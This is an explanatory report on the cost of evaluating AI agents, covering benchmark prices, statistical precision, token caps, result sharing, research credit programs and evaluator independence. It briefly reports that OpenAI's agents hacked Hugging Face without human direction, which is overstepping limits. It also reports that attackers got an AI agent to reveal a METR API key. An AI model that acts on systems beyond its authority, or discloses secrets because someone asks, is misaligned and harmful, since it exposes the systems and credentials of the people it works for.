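Testing language models was already expensive before agents. In 2022, Stanford researchers released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, such as answering questions and summarizing text. API fees per model ranged from $85 for a small OpenAI model to $10,926 for J1-Jumbo, from the Israeli company AI21. The open models needed 540 to 4,200 processor hours each. The whole project used about $100,000 worth of API calls and computing.

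The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost less in total, about $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts, but covered nine models instead of 30. That averages $1.84 per rollout, or about $494 for each combination of model and benchmark. An independent reproduction cost $46,000 for 242 runs, each testing one agent on a whole benchmark.

Individual runs can cost far more or less than those averages. On GAIA, which tests general assistants that have to search the web and read files, one run cost from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model, the scaffold and the number of tokens used. The higher figure doesn't include caching discounts, so the actual cost may have been lower.

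| Evaluation | Cost | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, one model, 2022 | $85 to $10,926 | 42 scenarios |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | $4 to $1,600 | One agent's attempts at 50 software faults |
| GAIA | $7.80 to $2,829 | One agent's attempts at the whole test |
| MLE-bench | About $5,500 | One agent's attempts at 75 competitions |
| PaperBench | About $9,500 | One agent's attempts at 20 papers, with grading by o3-mini |
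| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | About $40,000 | Nine models on nine benchmarks |

*Source: Hugging Face, April 2026. The HELM range covers only models tested through an API.*

Some evaluations already cost five figures in 2022, when the most expensive HELM evaluation cost more than a PaperBench evaluation does now. That HELM evaluation covered 42 scenarios, while a PaperBench evaluation covers one attempt at each of 20 tasks. An evaluator now gets much less evidence for the same money, though the tasks are closer to real work.

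Developers sometimes spend far more than this on their own models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At that rate, the 1,500 attempts in the example would cost $4.5 million.

### Whether expensive runs score better

More expensive agent runs often score no higher than cheap ones. The GAIA run that cost about $2,829 used o3 with a general-purpose scaffold and got 28.5% of the tasks right. A different agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. On Online Mind2Web, which tests whether agents can use websites, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for $1,577, while one running GPT-5 scored 42% for $171. Chance could easily explain a two-point difference on 300 tasks, but not a ninefold difference in cost.

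These pairs differ in both model and scaffold, so they don't show that extra money is useless when all else is equal. Another of the leaderboard's results comes closer to showing this, because accuracy fell in most runs when the researchers raised a model's reasoning effort. Hugging Face also cites a study of six agents on 300 business tasks, in which the most accurate setups cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as cheaper ones that performed about as well.

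The evidence that spending more raises scores is stronger for simpler tests. Gundlach and colleagues found that observation date alone explained 29% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores across all the models in their data, while date and running cost together explained 74%. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, scores improved only about half as fast once the researchers held cost constant. More expensive models tend to be larger and reason for longer, which evidently helps on hard science questions. Holding cost constant made much less difference on software repair and competition mathematics.

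An evaluator can't assume that an expensive setup gets the best performance from a model. Trying several scaffolds on a small sample would help, but it adds to the cost. One project spent $22,000 comparing agent setups and found that the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on the same tasks.

A faulty test also wastes money. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Running such an agent first costs almost nothing and would have revealed the fault before anyone paid to run a leading model.

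### The price of repeating a test

Most of these figures cover one attempt at each task. The next table shows how much repeated attempts would improve precision in the 500-task example. It assumes that the agent has an even chance of solving each task, which is when results vary most by chance.

| Attempts per task | Cost of the run | Margin of error from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,325 | 4.4 points |
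| 3 | $3,975 | 2.5 points |
| 8 | $10,600 | 1.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many attempts. If two models really differ by one point, even eight attempts per task will not reliably show which is better. More attempts also can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

Some evaluators instead want to know whether an agent succeeds every time. A company that lets an agent handle refunds cares more about this than about the agent's average success rate. On τ-bench, an agent's score could fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would solve only 1.7% of tasks all eight times (0.6⁸). The much higher figure suggests that the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, a difference that a single attempt at each task can't reveal.

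Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost about $76,000 per agent. By April 2026, the leaderboard had stopped adding new models so that its researchers could work on reliability. Their work helps readers trust the existing scores, but the pause leaves newer models untested.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

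AI companies often say that their models get cheaper every year, while evaluators complain that testing gets more expensive. Both claims are true because they refer to different models.

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured both trends. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, the commercial benchmarking firm, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. This is better than comparing prices per token, because a reasoning model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them.

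To measure the price of a given ability, one study fitted a regression relating the cost of a benchmark run to the model's score and the date. It excluded any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost, to focus on models that were good value at the time.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
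| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

*Source: Gundlach and colleagues. A factor below 1 means that the price rose.*

The estimate for software repair is too uncertain to be much use, because it rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall in prices. The other two estimates are clear enough. Better algorithms seem to have contributed most, cutting costs by a factor of about three a year, with cheaper hardware and competition accounting for the rest. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell fastest for the highest scores, by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest scores.

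Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If the best run on a benchmark cost $1,000 last year, then at these rates an evaluator could get the same score this year for $100 to $200, but testing the new highest-scoring model would cost $3,000 to $18,000.

The formula shows how an evaluation can cost more even when the price per token falls. At the same token counts, testing Claude Fable 5.2 costs about half as much as testing Claude Opus 4.1. But if the newer model takes twice as many steps on each task, 1,500 attempts cost $19,440, which is 63% more than the $11,925 for the older one.

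The upward trend is less certain than the downward one, because only five to seven models per benchmark set a record during the period. The data also predate the models now on sale. Average costs across all models rose less, and for SWE-bench Verified they stayed roughly flat, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test.

Falling prices help a researcher who wants to study a fixed level of ability or who can wait a year, but they don't help much with evaluating a new model in the first weeks after its release.

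### What an investigation costs

Investigating an incident can cost far more than running a benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without human direction, and researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the researchers used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI API credits and warned that doing so could weaken the investigation. METR says the credits lasted six days.

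That is about $67,000 a day, and ten times the cost of the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard. METR estimates that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. The formula is little help in estimating such a budget, because an investigation has no fixed list of tasks. Each finding raises new questions, and nobody knows at the start how many there will be.

OpenAI's inquiry suggests that $10 million is a realistic figure. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that the company said it had used 3 million GPU hours on the incident. At $2.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face assumes for an H100 chip, this would cost $7.5 million. OpenAI probably pays less for its own chips, but it also already had the records and knew its own systems, advantages an outside investigator would lack.

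Few independent evaluators could afford a $10 million investigation. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so one such investigation would use 14% of the money from an unusually successful fundraising drive. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had asked for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, so a single investigation would have cost as much as two of them for a year.

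### Who is priced out

Hugging Face argues that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run into technical problems, and that many evaluators are "already priced out". It points out that one GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. But it names no evaluator who gave up a test for lack of money, and cites no survey of how often this happens. It also cites research showing that industry's models were 29 times as large as academic ones in 2021, but that concerns the cost of building models, not testing them.

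The cost of ordinary benchmarks is unlikely to limit the best-funded institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's £66 million a year would pay for thousands of PaperBench evaluations, although a $10 million investigation would be a serious expense even there.

There is some better evidence that cost limits smaller groups. Even Epoch AI leaves some benchmarks to others because of the cost. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench because many groups could not afford the full one, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of its own benchmark. The cheaper version costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500, but it grades the agent's code without running it, so it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

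Gundlach and colleagues also think benchmarking has become too expensive for independent and academic groups, and that this has led to the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis. They value these firms' work but complain that the firms keep some information hidden or hard to find, including what their benchmarks cost to run. That makes it harder for a newcomer to plan a budget.

By the formula's rough estimate, a student with $500 could pay for 117 of the 1,500 attempts by Claude Fable 5.2 in the example above. If each attempt was at a different task, the score would have a margin of error of about nine points. That might be enough to show that a developer's claim was wildly wrong, but it could not separate two leading models a few points apart. The same $500 would pay for almost seven full runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cost of testing therefore pushes people with little money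 toward older and weaker models, even when they want to study the newest ones.

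## Cutting the cost and what is lost

An evaluator who can't afford a full run can pay less for the same tokens or use fewer of them. Discounts shouldn't affect the score. Testing fewer tasks mostly adds random error, which evaluators can estimate. Tight token limits and cheap graders are riskier because they can consistently raise or lower the score.

### Discounts and early stopping

If a provider charged half price for batches, the sixteen passes through GPQA Diamond in the earlier example would cost $315 instead of $630. Caching matters more for agents, and it cut the bill by more than half in the 500-task example.

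Evaluators can also stop an agent once its result is clear. Failing agents often repeat the same edit and get the same error, while others succeed early and carry on working. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that took 45 steps to repair a software fault but made its only change to the source code at step 23. Their system learns such patterns from other agents' completed runs. After each step it estimates the chances of success and failure, and it stops the run if either passes a threshold.

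With a 95% threshold on SWE-bench Verified, the system stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of their results correctly. This saved 26% of the steps and changed agents' scores by 1.1 points on average. A 75% threshold saved 63% of the steps but changed scores by 4.1 points.

The system predicted failure more reliably than success. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, only 69% of its predicted successes were correct at the recommended threshold with an agent scaffold that was new to it, compared with about 92% of its predicted failures. Stopping only the runs it predicts will fail is therefore safer, and doing so still saved 15% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified.

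Stopping only those runs can never raise a score, because stopping a run by mistake turns a success into a failure. Strong agents have more successes to lose, and on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, the top three agents lost 1.2 to 2.2 points, compared with an average loss of 0.9.

### Sampling error

Testing a model on fewer tasks makes its score less precise. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks the model solves and n is the number of tasks. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points on 500 tasks and 7.1 on 50. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so a score of 50% on 50 tasks is consistent with a true score from 36% to 64%.

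Comparisons between two models are often more precise than this suggests when both attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores.

### How item selection works

Choosing the questions carefully can reduce the error. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, did this with item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for human exams. In its simplest form, the theory gives each model an ability θ and each question two numbers: its difficulty b, and a, which measures how strongly the answer depends on ability. The chance of a correct answer is:

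*1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))*

If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The researchers' version allows for several kinds of ability. It works as follows:

1. Collect earlier models' results on every question and estimate each question's values.
2. Sort the questions into 100 groups with similar values, and keep the most typical question from each.
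3. Run the new model on those 100 questions, giving each a weight proportional to the size of its group.
4. Estimate the new model's ability from its answers, and use the formula to predict how it would do on the questions it skipped. Combine this prediction with the weighted score.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,000 questions, 100 selected questions were enough to estimate the full score with an average error of about two points. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, a random sample would need about 400 questions to match that error.

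Another early method, Flash-HELM, tests every model with little computing and then uses more to measure the leading ones precisely. According to Hugging Face, the research behind it found that HELM could use 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank models in nearly the same order.

Selected questions can become less representative as models change. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that patterns of right and wrong answers vary over time, and that simply grouping questions by those patterns can mislead when a model specializes in one subject. New models are the most likely to break the old patterns, and they are also the models evaluators most want to test.

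### Why agent tests compress badly

The savings for agents have been much smaller. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that nearly all agents solve or nearly all fail do little to distinguish them. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, which Hugging Face describes as a 2- to 3.5-fold saving.

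Even when the tested agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection method for each benchmark put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order on average, but predictions of the full score became much less accurate. The rule also fails when a benchmark has too few tasks of middling difficulty. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four out of 65.

Agent tests are hard to shorten for several reasons:

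- They often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks to begin with, and each remaining task still needs a long, expensive run.
- Success on one task says little about success on another. The average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across the eight benchmarks studied.
- Results depend on the scaffold as well as the model, so patterns from earlier agents may not apply to new ones.
- Most of the benchmarks had results from fewer than 40 agents, usually with one attempt per task, which leaves little data for choosing tasks.

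*Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only 20 tasks. The method compares how agents worked as well as whether they succeeded. It records six measures, including the number of steps, the share of failed tool calls and how often the agent checked its work, and then learns which tasks best predict the full score.

| Benchmark | Tasks in full test | Average error with 20 tasks | Pairs of agents in the right order |
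|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (tool use) | 800 | 4.2 points | 92% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 114 | 6.3 points | 84% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 89 | 2.9 points | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.7 points | 92% |
| APEX-Agents (professional work) | 480 | 3.8 points | 89% |

*Source: Guo and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their rank correlations, ignoring ties.*

An error of three to six points is smaller than random sampling would give, since 20 random tasks from a large benchmark would miss by about nine points on average for a model whose true accuracy is 50%. But it is still too large to tell leading models apart. The ranking results are also uncertain, because each APEX-Agents test ranked only about five agents.

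The method also needs full records of earlier agents' runs. Public records for APEX-Agents were too incomplete, so the researchers ran 26 models on all 480 tasks themselves. Running Claude Opus 4.8 alone cost about $10,900. That expense makes sense for a company that tests new agents every week, but not for an evaluator who wants to test one model once.

The savings can disappear when two agents are close. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used published results to measure how much of a benchmark an evaluator must run to reach the same verdict as the full test on which of two agents is better. The partial test had to cover every group of tasks, keep each kind of wrong verdict to 5% and leave no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, and τ-bench needed 25%. Of two benchmarks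 made up of software faults, SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and SWE-bench Lite did not meet the conditions even at 95%.

Huang's strictest test counts a lead of one task as a win, a margin few buyers would care about. SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks when an agent had to lead by five or ten points. Still, the results show why a well-preserved ranking can be misleading. Many of its comparisons may be easy ones between strong and weak agents, while readers want to know which of the top two is better.

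### New tasks or more repeats

For measuring average accuracy, evaluators usually learn more from attempting new tasks than from repeating old ones.

The standard error with repeats is √((B + W/k)/n), where n is the number of tasks and k is the number of attempts at each. B is the variance between tasks in the agent's chance of success, and W is the variance due to luck between attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. The next table shows three ways to use 500 attempts.

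| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 10 | 5.8 points |

The margins given earlier for repeated attempts were smaller because they covered only luck on a fixed set of tasks.

Running each task several times makes sense when a benchmark has no more tasks to run. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes three attempts at each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks but eight at each of Terminal-Bench's 89.

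Measuring reliability also requires repeats, as in the τ-bench example, because a single attempt at each task can't show whether an agent succeeds every time.

### What token caps hide

A token cap limits how much an agent can read and write on each task. Lowering the cap saves money on the longest attempts, but the agent then fails some tasks it would otherwise have solved.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). The researchers tested three generations of models from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They used up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. The models could submit several answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts the researchers told the model whether each answer was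 right or how well it had scored.

| Benchmark | Usual cap | Raised cap | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
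| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

*Source: McFadyen and colleagues.*

A tight cap may still hurt performance on the two software benchmarks, where the gains were small but the usual caps were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software performance by about 25%.

Some of the other gains should be read with caution. The FrontierMath result rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. The researchers also counted a problem as solved if any submitted answer was right, a more generous standard than most real uses allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not.

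The researchers also used earlier cybersecurity tests, which covered ten models and capped each attempt at 50 million or 100 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of short cybersecurity tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve. A longer simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Why newer models gain more

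Newer models generally gained more from high token caps because they could solve harder tasks and did so more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six benchmarks analyzed here. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped benefiting from extra tokens earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models are the most likely to solve those tasks.

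Capping the tokens a model can use can change conclusions about progress. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that leading models had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a person about two hours. With a cap of 50 million, the estimated task length rose to 14 hours, and its trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

### Why a capped score is a lower bound

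A success under a tight token cap shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that it ran out of tokens, so the score is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with more tokens. A longer run won't necessarily score higher, since models sometimes replace a correct answer with a worse one.

Testing more tasks reduces sampling error, which can make a score too high or too low, but the score would still be too low if the cap stayed the same. An evaluator with little money therefore tends to understate what models can do, especially the newest models on the hardest tasks. In a test of dangerous abilities, this error makes a model look safer than it is.

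Evaluators can check for this at no extra cost by recording how many tokens each success took. If the score was 40% at half the cap and 43% at the full cap, it was still rising and the cap was probably too low. But it may be impossible to find the point where the score stops rising. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though the gains eventually shrank.

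### Cheaper graders

A cheap grading model can distort scores in ways that more testing won't fix. Suppose the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly would appear to score 27%, and one that answers 90% correctly would appear to score 86.5%. The gap would shrink from 70 points to 59.5. The errors could also favor one model if the grader is more likely to accept answers written in that model's style.

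McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to grade HealthBench, and suggest that limits in the grading might partly explain why extra tokens barely raised scores there. An evaluator can estimate a cheap grader's errors by having a person or a stronger model regrade a random sample of answers. Where a program can check the answer, as in most software tests, the program is usually cheaper and more consistent than a person or a stronger model.

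### Sharing results instead of repeating tests

Evaluators could also save money by using each other's results. Hugging Face complains that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model, because most published results leave out the individual answers.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format and a public database for such results. Each record can show who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how they calculated the score. A separate file can hold every prompt and reply, including an agent's tool calls. Converters translate the logs of three widely used testing programs into the format.

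By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agents or repeated runs.

Such records could also help evaluators decide which tests to run. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its other scores, and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) makes predictions from earlier models' stored replies. But these predictions rely on patterns in past results, so they are a poor substitute for testing a new model that may not follow those patterns.

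Missing details are the main obstacle to relying on someone else's run. About 98% of the results in the database don't identify the service that ran the model, even though hosts can return different answers from the same weights. The testing software also affects scores. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with one program and 48.8% with another.

Even detailed records can conflict. Batzner and colleagues repeated published tests of three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the individual scores. On one benchmark, the same instructions had selected different examples. On another, one model's published replies were blank and had received zeros, while its new replies earned some points. The shared format made these problems visible, but researchers can't use it to recover settings that nobody recorded.

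Evaluators may also have good reasons not to share. Publishing full transcripts can expose secret test questions, which a developer could then use to train its next model. Shared results are least useful just after a release, when few people outside the developer have tested the new model.

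## Credits and subsidized computing for evaluators

Evaluators who can't reuse existing results or afford to run a benchmark themselves can ask for help paying for it. AI developers give away API credits, cloud companies give away computing, and some governments offer researchers time on public computing systems. Most of the published offers are small and expire within a year.

### Credits from AI developers

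Through its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which they can spend on any of its publicly available models. Applicants must belong to a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research, and must work in a country where OpenAI offers its API. The company's preferred topics include alignment, fairness, misuse and robustness, but it considers others.

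OpenAI's research credits expire after 12 months. The company doesn't extend them, but researchers can apply again. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually wait another four to six weeks for the credits, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Someone who applied in April to test a new model would probably get them in July or August. The grant doesn't raise the account's rate limits, and researchers who change universities can't take their credits with them.

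Recipients must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and anyone suspended during safety research has to use the ordinary appeals process. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research publications about the API, including work on its weaknesses. But if a publication concerns security or misuse, the company "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users", and the policy doesn't say what those actions might be.

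Anthropic has a similar program for outside researchers who study AI safety. Each award covers one project, and researchers must reapply for more, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of the resources evaluators depend on.

Anthropic offers much more to scientists who use Claude in their own work, up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science program as of August 2026. A project to benchmark Claude might not qualify. Under the program's rules, Anthropic chooses the recipients at its sole discretion and can cancel the program at any time. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews. They must also let Anthropic use their names and photographs in advertising, which an independent evaluator of Claude would have good reason to refuse.

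OpenAI has also been more generous to users than to testers. In July 2026 it announced free access to its most advanced models for 100,000 academics through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The offer covers ChatGPT, where OpenAI's terms have banned automated collection, so it is of little use for a large benchmark.

Google's Gemini Academic Program suits benchmarking best. In October 2025, Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* listed evaluations and benchmarks first among its preferred topics. Academic researchers in supported countries could get credits and higher rate limits. Google reviewed applications monthly, published no standard credit amount, and could withdraw credits at its discretion.

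### Cloud credits and public computing

Google also gives away credits for its cloud services, which can pay for rented processors. According to Google's *Application guidelines*, faculty and postdoctoral researchers can get one award of up to $5,000, and PhD students can get $1,000 a year. Faculty who refer two other qualified applicants may qualify for a second. Decisions take six to eight weeks. Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* forbid commercial use, which rules out a firm that sells its evaluations. In guidance from 2024, Google asked recipients to acknowledge the credits in their publications and described the program as "not designed to fully fund research".

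In 2023, Microsoft ran a program that gave academics access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Only full-time faculty could lead a project, and the call for proposals was open for less than three weeks, according to Microsoft Research's *How to apply*. The program's successor, described in Microsoft Research's *Agentic AI Research and Innovation*, organizes joint research on AI agents.

Microsoft also contributes to the largest public program in the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) started NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will receive $35 million over five years to set up and run NAIRR's operations center.

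NAIRR's topics include AI safety, reliability and security, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). Evaluators compete with researchers in many other fields, including cancer treatment and agriculture. Small start-up requests get an answer within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit for larger requests in 2024.

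| Program | Amount | Who can apply | Duration and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 | Researchers at universities, research organizations and nonprofits | 12 months, then a new application |
| Anthropic program for outside researchers | No amount in the study | Outside researchers | One project, then a new application |
| Google Gemini Academic Program | No standard amount | Academic researchers in supported countries | At Google's discretion |
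| Google Cloud research credits | $5,000 for faculty and postdocs, $1,000 a year for PhD students | Academic researchers | 365 days; PhD students can reapply yearly |
| NAIRR | Capped for start-up projects only | Researchers based in the United States | Up to 3 months for start-up projects, 12 months for research |

*Sources: OpenAI; Adan and colleagues; Google, October 2025; Google; NAIRR guides, 2024 to 2026.*

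Public computing mostly helps people who test models they can download. For example, Voltage Park gave NAIRR one million hours on H100 chips, according to the NSF. That is enough to run one copy of Kimi K3 on 18 chips, the minimum it needs, for more than six years. But evaluators can't use those hours to run closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, which they can't download. The UK's AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, has the same limitation.

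NAIRR can offer access to some commercial models because companies have donated it. UCR Research Computing's *KB008* lists API credits for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft has offered $20 million in Azure credits, which researchers can use for OpenAI's models. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* warns that some NAIRR resources may leave the catalog once projects have claimed them.

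### What a grant buys

The next table compares three sizes of grant with the agent evaluations priced earlier.

| Grant | Average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard ($494) | Three attempts at each of 500 tasks ($3,975) | PaperBench, one agent ($9,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (OpenAI) | 2 runs | A quarter of a run | A tenth of a run |
| $5,000 (Google Cloud, faculty) | 10 runs | 1.3 runs | Half a run |
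| $50,000 (Anthropic, science projects) | 101 runs | 12.6 runs | 5 runs |

OpenAI's grant is enough for a pilot, a multiple-choice test or an evaluation of a cheap agent, but not for most evaluations of a leading model on long tasks. Comparing models from several developers takes several applications, because each company's credits pay only for the models it sells. The grants may also arrive at different times.

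Some evaluators get far more credits than the published programs offer. Thieves used a stolen METR API key to spend $600,000 worth of donated credits in three weeks, according to METR (2026). That amount would have paid for the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard fifteen times, and equals 600 of OpenAI's largest research grants. OpenAI and Anthropic allow $200,000 a month at their highest standard tiers, so the key evidently had higher limits than an ordinary customer's.

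METR did not name the developer that donated the credits. One of its researchers had put the key on a personal cloud server, in an app whose login protection had silently failed. The attackers asked an AI agent on the server to reveal the key.

METR's own use also seems to be large, although the theft does not measure it. Staff missed the theft partly because they were used to evaluations that consumed huge numbers of tokens and produced strange errors. The credits were also free, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

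### Who controls an evaluation

In a November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues examine who controls evaluators' resources, not just the size of grants. They separate control of the design (what to test and how to score it) from control of the infrastructure (the computers, data, money and access to models). Their framework is called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers both kinds of control. Access means the terms on which evaluators get resources, and adequacy means whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, publish, and continue the work without a supplier's approval.

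The researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three people separately coded every project using public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They rated the African participants' independence as none, minimal, partial or high.

| Project | Subject | Control of design | Control of infrastructure | Independence |
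|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test | Safety in ten languages | External | External | None |
| Joint test of agents | Fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google | Cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona | Fetal ultrasound | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness | African | External | Partial |
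| AfroBench | 15 kinds of language task | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Reasoning, mathematics and knowledge | African | External | Partial |
| Lelapa | A small African language model | African | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird | Speech recognition | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets | African | African | High |
| Qhala | Critique of a medical benchmark | African | None used | Critique only |
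| Rwanda review | AI in higher education | African | None used | Analysis only |

*Source: Adan and colleagues.*

Evaluators who controlled only the design of their tests were never more than partly independent. The clearest case is Uhura, for which the African research community Masakhane translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The team chose the design and published the results itself, but it relied on free credits from OpenAI, and several coauthors worked there. The testing would have stopped if the companies had closed the team's accounts.

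Assembling enough support can take a lot of work. For IrokoBench, researchers led by Masakhane had three tests translated by hand into 17 African languages, drawing on five short-term sources: the Lacuna Fund (a charity-backed fund for datasets), computing credits from Oracle, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, a Google academic program, and a grant from Cohere's research arm. AfroBench covered 64 languages with credits from Google and OpenAI, and its creators also made a smaller version so that others could afford to run it.

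Sunbird and SAfriSenti, the two projects rated high, needed little money. The Hewlett Foundation paid for Sunbird, in Uganda, to use high-end processors for about 20 hours, which would cost $50 at $2.50 an hour. The SAfriSenti team in South Africa used university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. But both projects used models they could run themselves. An evaluator with the same money who wanted to test Claude would still need Anthropic's permission, so these cases are weak evidence that a grant can make an evaluator independent of a commercial developer.

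The researchers acknowledge that the link between control and independence also comes partly from their definitions. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, and a team that doesn't control its resources can't be sure of doing either. Because they studied only twelve projects, they present the result as a documented pattern, not a statistical finding.

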